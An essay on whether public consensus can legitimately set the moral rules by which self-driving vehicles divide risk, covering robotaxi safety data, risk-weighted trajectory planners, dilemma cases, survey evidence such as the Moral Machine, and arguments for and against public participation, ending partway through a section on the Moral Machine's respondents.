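# Whether public consensus can legitimately set the moral rules for self-driving vehicles

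## The moral choices self-driving vehicles make and who makes them now

In a self-driving vehicle, software does all the driving, at least within set limits of place and conditions, so nobody inside has to watch the road. Driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise still need a person who stays alert and ready to take over. Today's robotaxis are Level 4 on the automation scale used by the engineering body SAE International, which means they drive without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, a vehicle that could drive anywhere in any conditions, does not exist yet.

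Any car puts people at risk. A human driver divides that risk among them by habit and reflex, a little differently each time. In a self-driving fleet, somebody decides beforehand how the software will divide it, and the same setting then applies to thousands of cars. Most of the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who share the street with those cars never chose the vehicles or their rules. Whether public agreement could give such rules authority, even over people who would have chosen differently, is a question of political philosophy as much as of engineering.

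### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It operated in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November its cars were making more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The fleet numbers roughly 4,000, and the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a report cited in Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

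*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from company results that Baidu's Apollo Go, the big Chinese service, had a presence in 30 cities by October, some of them only for testing, and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. In December Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor.

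Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made an independent estimate using data from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall reduction at 68%, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's 82%.

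This record has gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study included no freeway driving, and that robotaxis often travel empty, which lowers the injury count because fewer people are there to get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, based on state filings, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But an empty car is just as dangerous to a cyclist as a full one, so the objection about empty cars doesn't apply to the figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

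Still, a low crash rate shows little about how the software divides the remaining risk, so that has to be examined in the software itself. In Waymo's data, crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% rarer than the human benchmark, while those that set off an airbag in any vehicle were only 82% rarer. This gap more likely reflects the kinds of crashes that remain than software that puts its own passengers first. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and front-to-rear crashes, which fell by only 41%, make up the largest share of the remaining airbag cases. In many of those, a human driver may have run into the back of a robotaxi.

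### How driving software distributes risk

Driving software works in a rapid loop. Sensors detect what is around the car, and a prediction model estimates where each road user will go next. A planner then generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, scores them and passes the best-scoring one to the steering and brakes.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) publishes the scoring method of a research planner from the Technical University of Munich. The planner is not the software of a commercial fleet. For every candidate path, it calculates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, which is scored from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The probability is based on uncertainty about where other people will move. The harm is estimated with a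 formula fitted to American crash records that uses speed, mass, and the angle and area of impact. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

Mass matters a great deal in that formula. If a 2-tonne car and an 18-tonne lorry collide head-on, both at 50 km/h, their closing speed is 100 km/h. The car's share of that is 18/(2 + 18), so its speed changes by 90 km/h and the lorry's by 10 km/h, and the people in the car face nearly all the danger.

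The planner next sorts the paths. If a path exceeds a set "maximum acceptable risk", the planner keeps it only as a fallback for moments when nothing better exists. From the acceptable paths it picks the one with the lowest cost, a sum of terms for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk term is itself a weighted sum:

*risk cost = a × average risk + b × inequality of risk + c × worst possible harm − a × risk that people are responsible for themselves*

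A large *a* favours paths with the lowest total risk to everyone, and a large *b* favours paths on which road users face similar risks. The third term depends on the severity of the worst possible collision, however improbable, and so protects whoever stands to lose most. The last term reduces the consideration given to someone who, for example, breaks a traffic rule, though never to zero. When no acceptable path is left, the vehicle ignores comfort and progress and chooses a path based only on risk.

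One traffic situation shows why these numbers matter. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide and come nearer to the lorry, or stay behind. The figures below are invented. They show the expected serious injuries per million such encounters, excluding those to the lorry driver, whose risk is slight.

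| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Staying behind is safest for both people, but it takes longer. If the engineers give progress a heavy weight, the car will pass, and how it passes depends on the remaining weights. It passes close if the software minimises total risk, because the total is 6 rather than 7, and wide if the software gives equality the most weight. The maximum acceptable risk can override these weights. A cap of 4 for any one person excludes the close pass, and a cap of 2 excludes both. A clearance, a speed or a braking threshold has the same effect as an instruction to protect the passenger or the cyclist, even if nobody wrote one.

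Simulations suggest that the choice of weights affects how much risk road users face. Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios with three planners: one that minimised only the car's own risk, one that ignored risk, and their own, which weighted its principles equally. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner left the car with about the same risk as the planner that minimised only the car's risk, but the risks for others, especially cyclists and pedestrians, were significantly lower. The results for harm in the simulated collisions were less clear. For road users outside the car as a whole, harm was similar under these two planners, but this comparison rests on few collisions.

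Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be quite safe according to its own sensors, while the driver it passes, who cannot tell what it will do, faces a larger risk. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised risk from the car's perspective alone with one that also considered other road users' perspectives. The broader planner raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3%. A planner that considered only the other road users' perspectives did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car.

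The results show that two competent planners, given the same road, can divide the danger quite differently. The percentages do not show how many injuries a real city would avoid, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car's next move.

### Dilemma cases and everyday driving

Public discussion has focused on a different kind of choice, the dilemma case, in which every available manoeuvre is expected to harm someone and the software must in effect choose whom to harm. The idea comes from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. It reached a mass audience through the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a car should spare.

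Such cases seldom occur. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a study by legal and engineering scholars in Hungary, reviews the objections to the thought experiment: real traffic offers more than two options, nobody can calculate in advance who would be injured, and developers concentrate on avoiding collisions. The study still defends the thought experiment as a way to reveal people's moral beliefs, which seems fair as long as nobody treats it as a specification for how vehicles should behave.

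The overtaking example is not a dilemma, because the car can stay behind and almost always nobody gets hurt whichever path it takes. It would become one if the lorry swerved mid-pass and left no path free of a collision. The ordinary version matters more because it happens far more often. Over ten million encounters, on the invented figures, switching from passing close to passing wide would prevent 20 serious injuries to cyclists and cause 30 to passengers. Nobody could identify those people in advance, and no single trip would look like a moral decision.

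The philosopher Patrick Lin made much the same point in 2016. According to the summary in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), he argued that settings for braking, following distance and room for cyclists are already moral choices about who bears how much risk. An expert group advising the European Commission later treated dilemma cases as the extreme end of risk management, a view that Geisslinger and colleagues share. A rule for dilemma cases would therefore cover only a small part of the broader subject of how risk is distributed.

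### Who decides now

Engineers now make most of the moral choices built into self-driving vehicles. Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the vehicle's designer currently has to balance safety, travel efficiency and ethics. Designers work for companies that sell to passengers, and Geisslinger and colleagues point out that passengers have a personal reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the harm to others. That preference gives manufacturers a reason to favor their customers over people who aren't customers, such as the cyclist in the overtaking example.

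Regulators set outer limits on how self-driving vehicles behave. When they set a speed limit or a minimum following distance, they accept some risk to keep traffic moving, although laws are rarely written in those terms. Regulators can also take cars off the road. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November, Popa reports. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles after similar incidents in the spring.

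That is considerable power, but the order concerned where the cars may drive, not how much room they leave a cyclist on a city street. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated vehicles, though the national road-safety agency is now drafting one. Germany, Britain and the United Nations have made their own rules. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) asks that manufacturers also give road users a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how the cars behave around cyclists, blocked lanes and emergency crews. His reason is that crash statistics miss hazards such as a robotaxi blocking a bike lane.

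Courts get involved after someone has been hurt. In one of the proposals that Chen and colleagues survey, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld would replace the law's usual standard, the reasonable driver, with the reasonable operation of a properly functioning automated system. A court that found a close pass unreasonable under that standard could change how much clearance a whole fleet leaves. But it would be ruling on the facts of one crash, with only the parties to that case before it.

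The cyclist therefore has some influence on the rule, by voting for the representatives who oversee the regulator or by making a claim after an injury, but neither means the cyclist has agreed to it.

### Legitimacy, correctness and acceptance

Would such agreement matter? The answer depends on what one expects it to supply, and here it is easy to confuse three things.

Legitimacy is a rule-maker's right to impose a rule on people, including those who disagree with it. It depends on who made the rule and how, so a legitimate rule can be a bad one. A rule is morally correct if it is the right rule, regardless of who made it or how many people support it. Social acceptance means only that people put up with a rule or a technology in practice.

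A rule can be legitimate, correct or accepted without being either of the other two. Suppose an elected parliament, after proper hearings and a free vote, sets a clearance for overtaking cyclists that turns out to injure more people than the alternatives. Cyclists protest and passengers stop booking. The law is legitimate, but it is neither correct nor accepted. Suppose instead that an engineer secretly programs the best clearance. This setting is correct, but nobody gave the engineer authority to decide it for a city, and the public is furious when the news comes out. Finally, suppose a company trims the clearance to shorten its trips. Passengers like the quicker rides, and cyclists blame the close passes on traffic in general. Everyone goes along with the setting, although it is wrong and the company had no right to impose it.

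The last case is less far-fetched than it may look. The head of GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, responded to the insurance institute's study by complaining that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). If a society can get used to those deaths, its getting used to robotaxis is little evidence that their rules are right.

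*According to Whose Morals?* shows how easily legitimacy is confused with acceptability. It argues that programming moral decisions requires "legal and social legitimacy", but the public framework it recommends is meant to establish the "social acceptability" of the software's decisions. Good marketing might achieve social acceptability. The study comes closer to describing legitimacy when it says people need to know the principles a car will follow and be able to agree to them.

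### Three senses of consensus

Agreement is no simpler a notion. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights in their planner open and write that these should come from "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users". As the next step they propose user studies to record which weights each person prefers. But a set of recorded preferences is a long way from something all road users have agreed on. Consensus, or general agreement on a rule, can mean at least three things:

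- **Majority opinion:** more than half of the people favour the rule, taking their views as they stand.
- **Agreement after discussion:** people come to share a view once they have learned the facts and heard one another out.
- **A rule all could accept:** nobody has a good reason to reject the rule, even if some would have preferred another. This is a test of reasons, and a count of supporters cannot settle it.

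Suppose a town asks its 100 residents, most of whom travel by car, about the overtaking example. Without discussing it first, 55 choose the close pass because it gets them past the cyclist and keeps them clear of the lorry, so the close pass is the majority opinion.

The same people then meet for a weekend. They see the figures in the table and hear from cyclists what a close pass is like. Many had not realised that a close pass exposes the cyclist to five times the passenger's risk. The discussion produces broad agreement on a different rule. By Sunday evening, 80 of them support the wide pass, which divides the danger more evenly and still doesn't make anyone wait.

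Twenty people still object, with good reason. The wide pass exposes a passenger to four times the risk of staying behind and saves only perhaps half a minute. A cyclist can make a similar objection to both ways of passing. The only objection to staying behind is the delay, and half a minute matters little compared with a serious injury. On these figures, staying behind is the rule everyone could accept, although hardly anybody chose it at the start.

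The example's numbers were chosen to make the answers differ, and with other numbers they would agree. A longer delay would change the last answer in particular. If the road runs for ten miles with nowhere to pull over and a queue builds up behind the car, the people in the queue, one of whom may be on the way to a hospital, also have a serious complaint. A vote would still produce a winner, but there may be no rule that everyone could accept.

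## The argument for letting the public set the rules

Even on a road where no rule suits everyone, the cars must either pass the cyclist or stay behind, so somebody has to choose. A common answer is that the choice belongs to the people who live with the danger. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. Self-driving vehicles impose risk on people who never consented to it.
2. Reasonable people disagree about how to divide that risk.
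3. No expert or company has natural authority to settle the disagreement for everyone else.
4. The vehicles need a common rule.
5. So the people affected should settle the rule together.

Strictly, the fifth line doesn't follow from the other four, because a lottery among the candidate rules would also respect the disagreement without putting an expert or a company in charge. The argument also needs a democratic principle: when people need a shared rule and none of them has a right to command the others, each should have an equal part in making it. Few people in a democracy would reject that principle, but it is an assumption. It also makes this an argument about legitimacy, which doesn't imply that the public will choose the morally correct rule.

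### Risk without consent

The first premise seems to rule out too much. Every human driver puts strangers at risk without asking them, and if that were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to drive to work or deliver a parcel. Cyclists may even have less to complain about than before, since Waymo's cars have hurt them far less often than human drivers would have. If their risk has gone down, it is unclear why they should get a say in the rules.

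One reason is that somebody still has to decide how to divide the smaller risk, and the cyclist hasn't agreed to any particular division. Hölzer (2025), a doctoral researcher who also works on automated-driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, adds in the review essay *Enter Technico* that even a safer system could shift danger from passengers to more vulnerable road users, though Waymo's figures show no sign of that so far. But even if the cyclist is no worse off, she can fairly ask who decided that a car wouldn't leave her another half metre when doing so would have delayed it by two seconds.

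Someone who has to cycle to work does not consent to the risk from self-driving vehicles just by using the road. She is in much the same position as the man in David Hume's 1748 example, who is carried aboard a ship asleep and does not consent to the captain's rule by declining to jump into the sea. Her lack of consent doesn't make the risk wrong, but it does mean that the rule governing it needs authority from somewhere else.

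### Disagreement and expertise

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that good moral philosophy would not remove the disagreement in the second premise, even if that disagreement came from confusion. They are not relativists, and they ask the reader to suppose that somebody has found the correct moral theory and told the lawmakers. Other experts would still give incompatible advice. The lawmakers would have to decide how to handle this disagreement, and they could not use moral theory to do so, because moral theory is what the experts disagree about.

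Even a single panel can split this way. Germany's 2016 ethics commission recommended programming vehicles to reduce the number of injuries and also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine team, presents this as an attempt to fit two contradictory expert opinions into one recommendation.

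The need for expertise is a more serious challenge to the third premise. Traffic safety is technical, most people have never had to think about closing speeds, and the public doesn't vote on how much weight a bridge should carry. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which defends residents' power over AI in public space, answers that residents should control objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts should work within those limits. Under that arrangement, engineers would report how another half metre of clearance affects injury rates, and the public would decide how much delay the extra clearance is worth.

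This division is harder to maintain in software than in theory. To build the Munich planner, somebody had to decide how a broken leg compares with a death and whether age and gender should count. Those are moral choices, although they look like engineering decisions. Experts will keep making some of them whatever the public decides, and the public can control only the ones it knows about.

A company can appeal to ownership as well as expertise, since it built the car. Ownership normally lets it choose the car's colour and the price of a ride, but not how much danger people nearby must accept. The law limits what a factory may put into a river for the same reason.

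### Could each owner choose?

Disagreement doesn't always call for a common rule. People disagree deeply about religion, and liberal societies let each person follow their own. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore a similar solution for dilemma cases. Passengers would choose among settings based on different moral principles. One could put herself first, while another could count every life equally. The manufacturer would have to offer the choice and make sure the car carried it out. The idea is attractive because it requires no agreement from anyone and leaves the decision, and the burden of it, with a person in the car, much as human drivers decide now.

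The comparison with religion fails, however, because the passenger's setting determines what happens to the person in front of the car. John Stuart Mill, a defender of individual choice, held that society may use its power over people to prevent harm to others, and a passenger's setting can cause such harm. Patrick Lin's article *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) opposes adjustable ethics settings.

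Gogoll and Müller made a fuller case in 2017 for one mandatory setting for the whole of society. They argued that personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everybody rides and walks equally often, and every dilemma case sets one passenger against five pedestrians. If all cars minimise deaths, each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in a million, always as a passenger. If all cars protect their passengers, the risk rises to 5 in a million, always as a pedestrian. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

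| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0 | 5 |

Choosing the protective setting lowers a person's own risk by 1, whatever everyone else does. But if everyone chooses it, each person faces a risk of 5 instead of 1. A mandatory setting brings the risk back down to 1, so Gogoll and Müller consider it to be in people's own interest, even though many say they would refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them.

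The example works because everybody in it rides and walks equally often. A commuter who goes everywhere by car would lose from the mandatory setting, and a cyclist who never rides in a car would gain from it without giving anything up. So the argument shows that most people with mixed habits have a reason to want a common rule, but not that everyone does.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

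In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) examined whether people would really choose the protective car. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, recruiting a total of 1,928 American residents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They paid each participant 25 cents.

| Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
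| 182 | Whether it is more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 76% said yes |
| 451 | The same sacrifice, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians at risk | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, imagining a family member aboard | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
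| 267 | How to share 100 points among different programs | A program that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a regulation | Median of 21 with it, 59 without it |

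The most telling result comes from the fourth survey, where respondents rated the self-sacrificing program as highly for other people's cars as they did for its morality, but lower for their own. The same pattern was stronger in the third survey, where people rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality even with a relative in the car, but hardly anyone was keen to buy a car that would make it. Both results are what we would expect if Gogoll and Müller are right, and they support the fourth premise, that if buyers choose, most will choose to protect themselves.

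The surveys are more of a problem for the conclusion, because respondents also rejected the remedy, a mandatory setting. In the fifth survey, agreement with it was highest when a car's software could save ten people, but even then averaged only between 33 and 46 on a scale of 100. A vote among these people in 2015 would probably have failed, although most of them thought the setting was morally right.

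Respondents gave one answer as moral judges, another as buyers and a third when asked about the law, so anyone who wants the public to set the rules has to say which question it should answer. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish the programs people would accept as citizens from those they would accept as car owners. The argument for public authority needs the citizens' answer, since purchases already show what owners will accept.

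Bonnefon and colleagues also worried that a mandatory setting could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the best rule for dilemma cases would prevent 10 more. If the rule deterred just 2% of the people who would have switched, it would cause about 20 deaths a year while preventing about 10. A public that understood this could still legitimately adopt the rule, but it would be a poor rule.

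The surveys are old, and their respondents were people who do small jobs online. Every scenario specified outcomes with certainty, which is never possible in real traffic. The researchers warned that they had measured public attitudes when the issue was very new and that those attitudes might not last. Robotaxis now carry many passengers, but ridership doesn't test the finding because passengers aren't choosing between a car that would protect them and one that would sacrifice them to save others. Robotaxis do weaken the case for letting owners choose the rules, because the owner is a company. Unless each passenger can adjust the car for each trip, the company makes the choice for them.

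*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* defends a third option, which is to reject both personal and mandatory settings and have none at all. Hölzer similarly argues that a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve, because nobody can predict well enough what a swerve will do. That may well be wise in dilemma cases, but a rule to brake is still a shared rule that somebody has to adopt. In everyday driving, the setting can't be left out, because a car that overtakes a cyclist must do so at some distance.

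Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would go furthest towards uniformity by treating all the automated vehicles in a territory as a single fleet under one set of rules. They observe that most countries already don't leave speed, priority at crossroads or seat belts to individual conscience. The fourth premise requires less uniformity than that. Traffic still works when some cars are more cautious than others, so the vehicles only need to share a limit on the danger they may impose on other people. Within that limit, a passenger in no hurry could ask the car to keep a longer following distance than the law requires.

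### How much should the public decide?

People who accept the conclusion still disagree about how large a role it gives the public. The Moral Machine team proposes the smallest role, in which officials and experts decide and use large online surveys to learn what the public thinks. The team argues that even wise and well-meaning experts need some way to learn what the public's interest is. Ordinary polls are expensive and seldom reveal people's reasons. Public preferences could also break the tie when experts are split. Officials who reject those preferences, as the German commission did in refusing to favour the young over the old, can at least prepare an explanation.

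The team acknowledges that visitors to its website were internet users curious about driverless cars, and it doesn't want their answers coded into vehicles. This is a persuasive defence of collecting the data, but it falls short as an account of public authority because the public supplies information without deciding anything. A regulator could read the results, set them aside with a courteous explanation and still have done everything the team asks.

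Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues distinguish the moral question a driver faces from the political question a lawmaker faces. A driver whose brakes have failed asks "what shall I do?" and may understandably think of the child in the back seat. If the driver considers only their own interest, the question is prudential rather than moral. A lawmaker regulating the software has no such personal stake and asks what *we* should do, given our ends as a community and the means we have. They therefore argue that legislators should not look for the morally correct answer, obey the majority's moral intuitions or defer to philosophers. The fact that most people think a choice is right doesn't make it right. Surveys of moral preferences provide facts about society that can help a legislator design a workable law.

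Their approach will usually favour the pedestrians in the case of the failing brakes. If a community wants to save as many lives as possible, protecting the weaker party generally helps, and people who ride in cars are also pedestrians at other times. A community that ranked freedom above safety, as some do with guns, might pass different laws.

The distinction between moral and political questions may not achieve much here, since a community that asks how to treat its pedestrians fairly seems to be asking a moral question as a group. Somebody also has to find out what the community's ends are and how it ranks them, a task that Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues set aside as mainly empirical. But the cyclist and the impatient passenger both want safety and both want to get home, and they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. A legislator who declares that the community puts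 safety first has taken a side, and the evidence for that claim can only come from how people live, what they say and how they vote. Perhaps for this reason, Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues recommend consensus conferences, a form of agreement after discussion in which citizens meet experts and think about the public good.

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair make the boldest version of the argument in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill", a line Hölzer uses to open his review, and they think this decision calls for a broad public debate. Following the political philosopher David Miller, they hold that a theory of justice is supposed to guide action, so the people who must act on it have to be able to understand and use it. They therefore want philosophers to assist the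 public by formulating principles, tracing what follows from them and criticising bad arguments.

Paulo and Kirchmair would test public preferences against moral theories through collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP) and use human rights to break ties. They don't think that morality is simply whatever most laypeople believe, or whatever ethicists believe. Their method protects against majorities with morally objectionable preferences, but someone must run the test, and if ethicists decide which preferences count, much of the decision goes back to the experts.

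Letting the public set the rules depends on reading its views correctly, and Hölzer, who is broadly sympathetic, found an apparent error in the evidence. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that their most important finding may be that most people think it right to protect the larger group. They cite a study by Bigman and Gray that gave people the option of treating both groups equally, and report that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the two figures were apparently reversed. If he is right, about four in five people declined to choose by numbers when they had an alternative, which is close to the opposite of what the book reports.

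He also doubts that the public would be choosing between real options. Present systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and they cannot always count the people in front of them. A public vote to spare the young would require the software to make a distinction it can't reliably make.

### Himmelreich's objection

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich agrees that these questions are political. In 2018, as Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues recount, he argued that people who use trolley cases are looking for a moral solution to a matter of social arrangements. But democracies already have institutions for settling political questions. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to broader and deeper public participation in governing AI, all of which bear on self-driving vehicles.

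One objection is that the demand for public participation has weak grounds, because AI doesn't raise a new need for legitimacy. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reports his view that an AI system always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power. A robotaxi, for instance, belongs to a company that needs the state's permission to operate. He also argues that participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing structures of government. In Germany, for example, parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021 following groundwork by the ethics commission, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). Since the people's representatives had already legislated, it is unclear what another round of participation would add.

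Letting the public set the rules would certainly add burdens, and Himmelreich argues that they fall unfairly. The people with most at stake often lack the time, money and connections to take part. A bicycle courier who works ten hours a day encounters more robotaxis than almost anyone but is unlikely to spend a weekend discussing them, while a retired motorist might.

His fourth charge is moral short-sightedness: popular participation creates oversights of its own. The public's preoccupation with dilemma cases is a fairly good example. Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Hölzer notes that sensors have more difficulty detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage. Correcting this requires better sensors, which a vote cannot provide.

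*Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participation in AI development, supports part of this, though it is more favorable to participation. It warns that participatory exercises convened by companies or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics. If Waymo asked its riders how much room to leave cyclists, it would learn about its riders' views, but their answer would give it no authority over cyclists.

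### What a defender can answer

Himmelreich's target is narrower than his title suggests. Ting-an Lin observes in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* that he addresses only one way of governing AI democratically, through direct and broad participation. Elected institutions and small representative panels can also govern it democratically. The five-line argument doesn't require millions of people to vote on braking thresholds, because people can also settle a rule together by electing a parliament that makes it.

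The parliament still has to make that decision. Wielinga and Buijsman answer the charge of redundancy by arguing that any law leaves open choices that matter a great deal to the people affected. If a law required AI-generated content to carry a watermark, they say, nobody could conclude that the country had decided to let companies replace human translators with AI. Similarly, a law requiring vehicles to avoid harm doesn't settle how closely they should pass a cyclist, and engineers will decide that until some public body does.

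They explain what is wrong with this by drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who used *domination* to mean that some people set the conditions under which others act, and the others have no comparable power in return. This fits the cyclist closely, because the company's settings shape how she can ride to work and she has no say over them. The appeal to domination is also a better reply to Himmelreich's first objection than an appeal to good results, because it holds even if the company has chosen well.

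Taken strictly, the reply would go too far. A driving system contains thousands of settings, and if every setting parliament had not considered amounted to domination, nobody could delegate anything. The defender has to limit the claim to choices that significantly change who bears the danger. Clearance, speed near pedestrians and the maximum acceptable risk to one person would probably qualify, but the smoothness of the steering would not.

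Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people value having a say in the process apart from its effect on the outcome. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods among them. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, yet having the opportunity significantly improved how fair people thought the algorithm was. The result is suggestive, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may have thought it fairer because they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already done well. In any case, feeling that a procedure is fair is closer to social acceptance than to legitimacy.

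A defender can answer the objection about cost fairly easily. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and have them work more on governance, where they gain control, than on design, where they mostly supply free advice. *The urban right to AI* adds that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure and should scale the effort to the risk. Paying 100 people $500 each for a weekend would cost $50,000, which is little for a rule that governs thousands of cars. The money would help the courier attend, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone listened to her, and Wielinga and Buijsman insist that participants' views must carry real weight.

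The remaining disagreement between the two sides is mostly about government agencies. Himmelreich concludes that AI should become more democratic through better administrative and executive bodies, and a defender of public authority could accept that if those bodies took up the questions that parliaments leave open. American agencies already invite public comment on the rules they propose, and the national road-safety agency is drafting a standard for automated vehicles. According to the Moral Machine team, the people who usually comment are those engaged enough to know that the period is open and able to follow the technical language. Manufacturers will certainly know it is open, but a cyclist who wants cars to leave another half metre of room will first have to find out.

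## What people say they want self-driving cars to do

Surveys can reach people who would never notice a regulator's call for comments. The biggest by far is the Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made on the project's website.

### How the Moral Machine worked

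The site opened in June 2016, and the published data run to December 2017. Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of two outcomes. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

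Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 came from about 26 million combinations, with two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Every dilemma also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

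With so many features changing at once, a single answer reveals little. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes to people's choices. For each feature they calculated:

*effect = probability of sparing characters who have the feature − probability of sparing characters who have the opposite one*

This is averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. An effect of 0 means that the feature made no difference. For age the effect was 0.49. When a dilemma sets the young against the old, exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effects:

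| Preference for sparing | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| The young over the old | 0.49 |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| The fit over the less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car doesn't swerve | 0.06 |

The characters that visitors spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals did worse than dogs.

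### Who answered, and where they differed

Participants in this experiment were visitors who chose to take part, rather than a sample selected by researchers. Most of those who filled in the optional questionnaire were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Forty million answers make the random error tiny, but they don't reduce the bias from self-selection.

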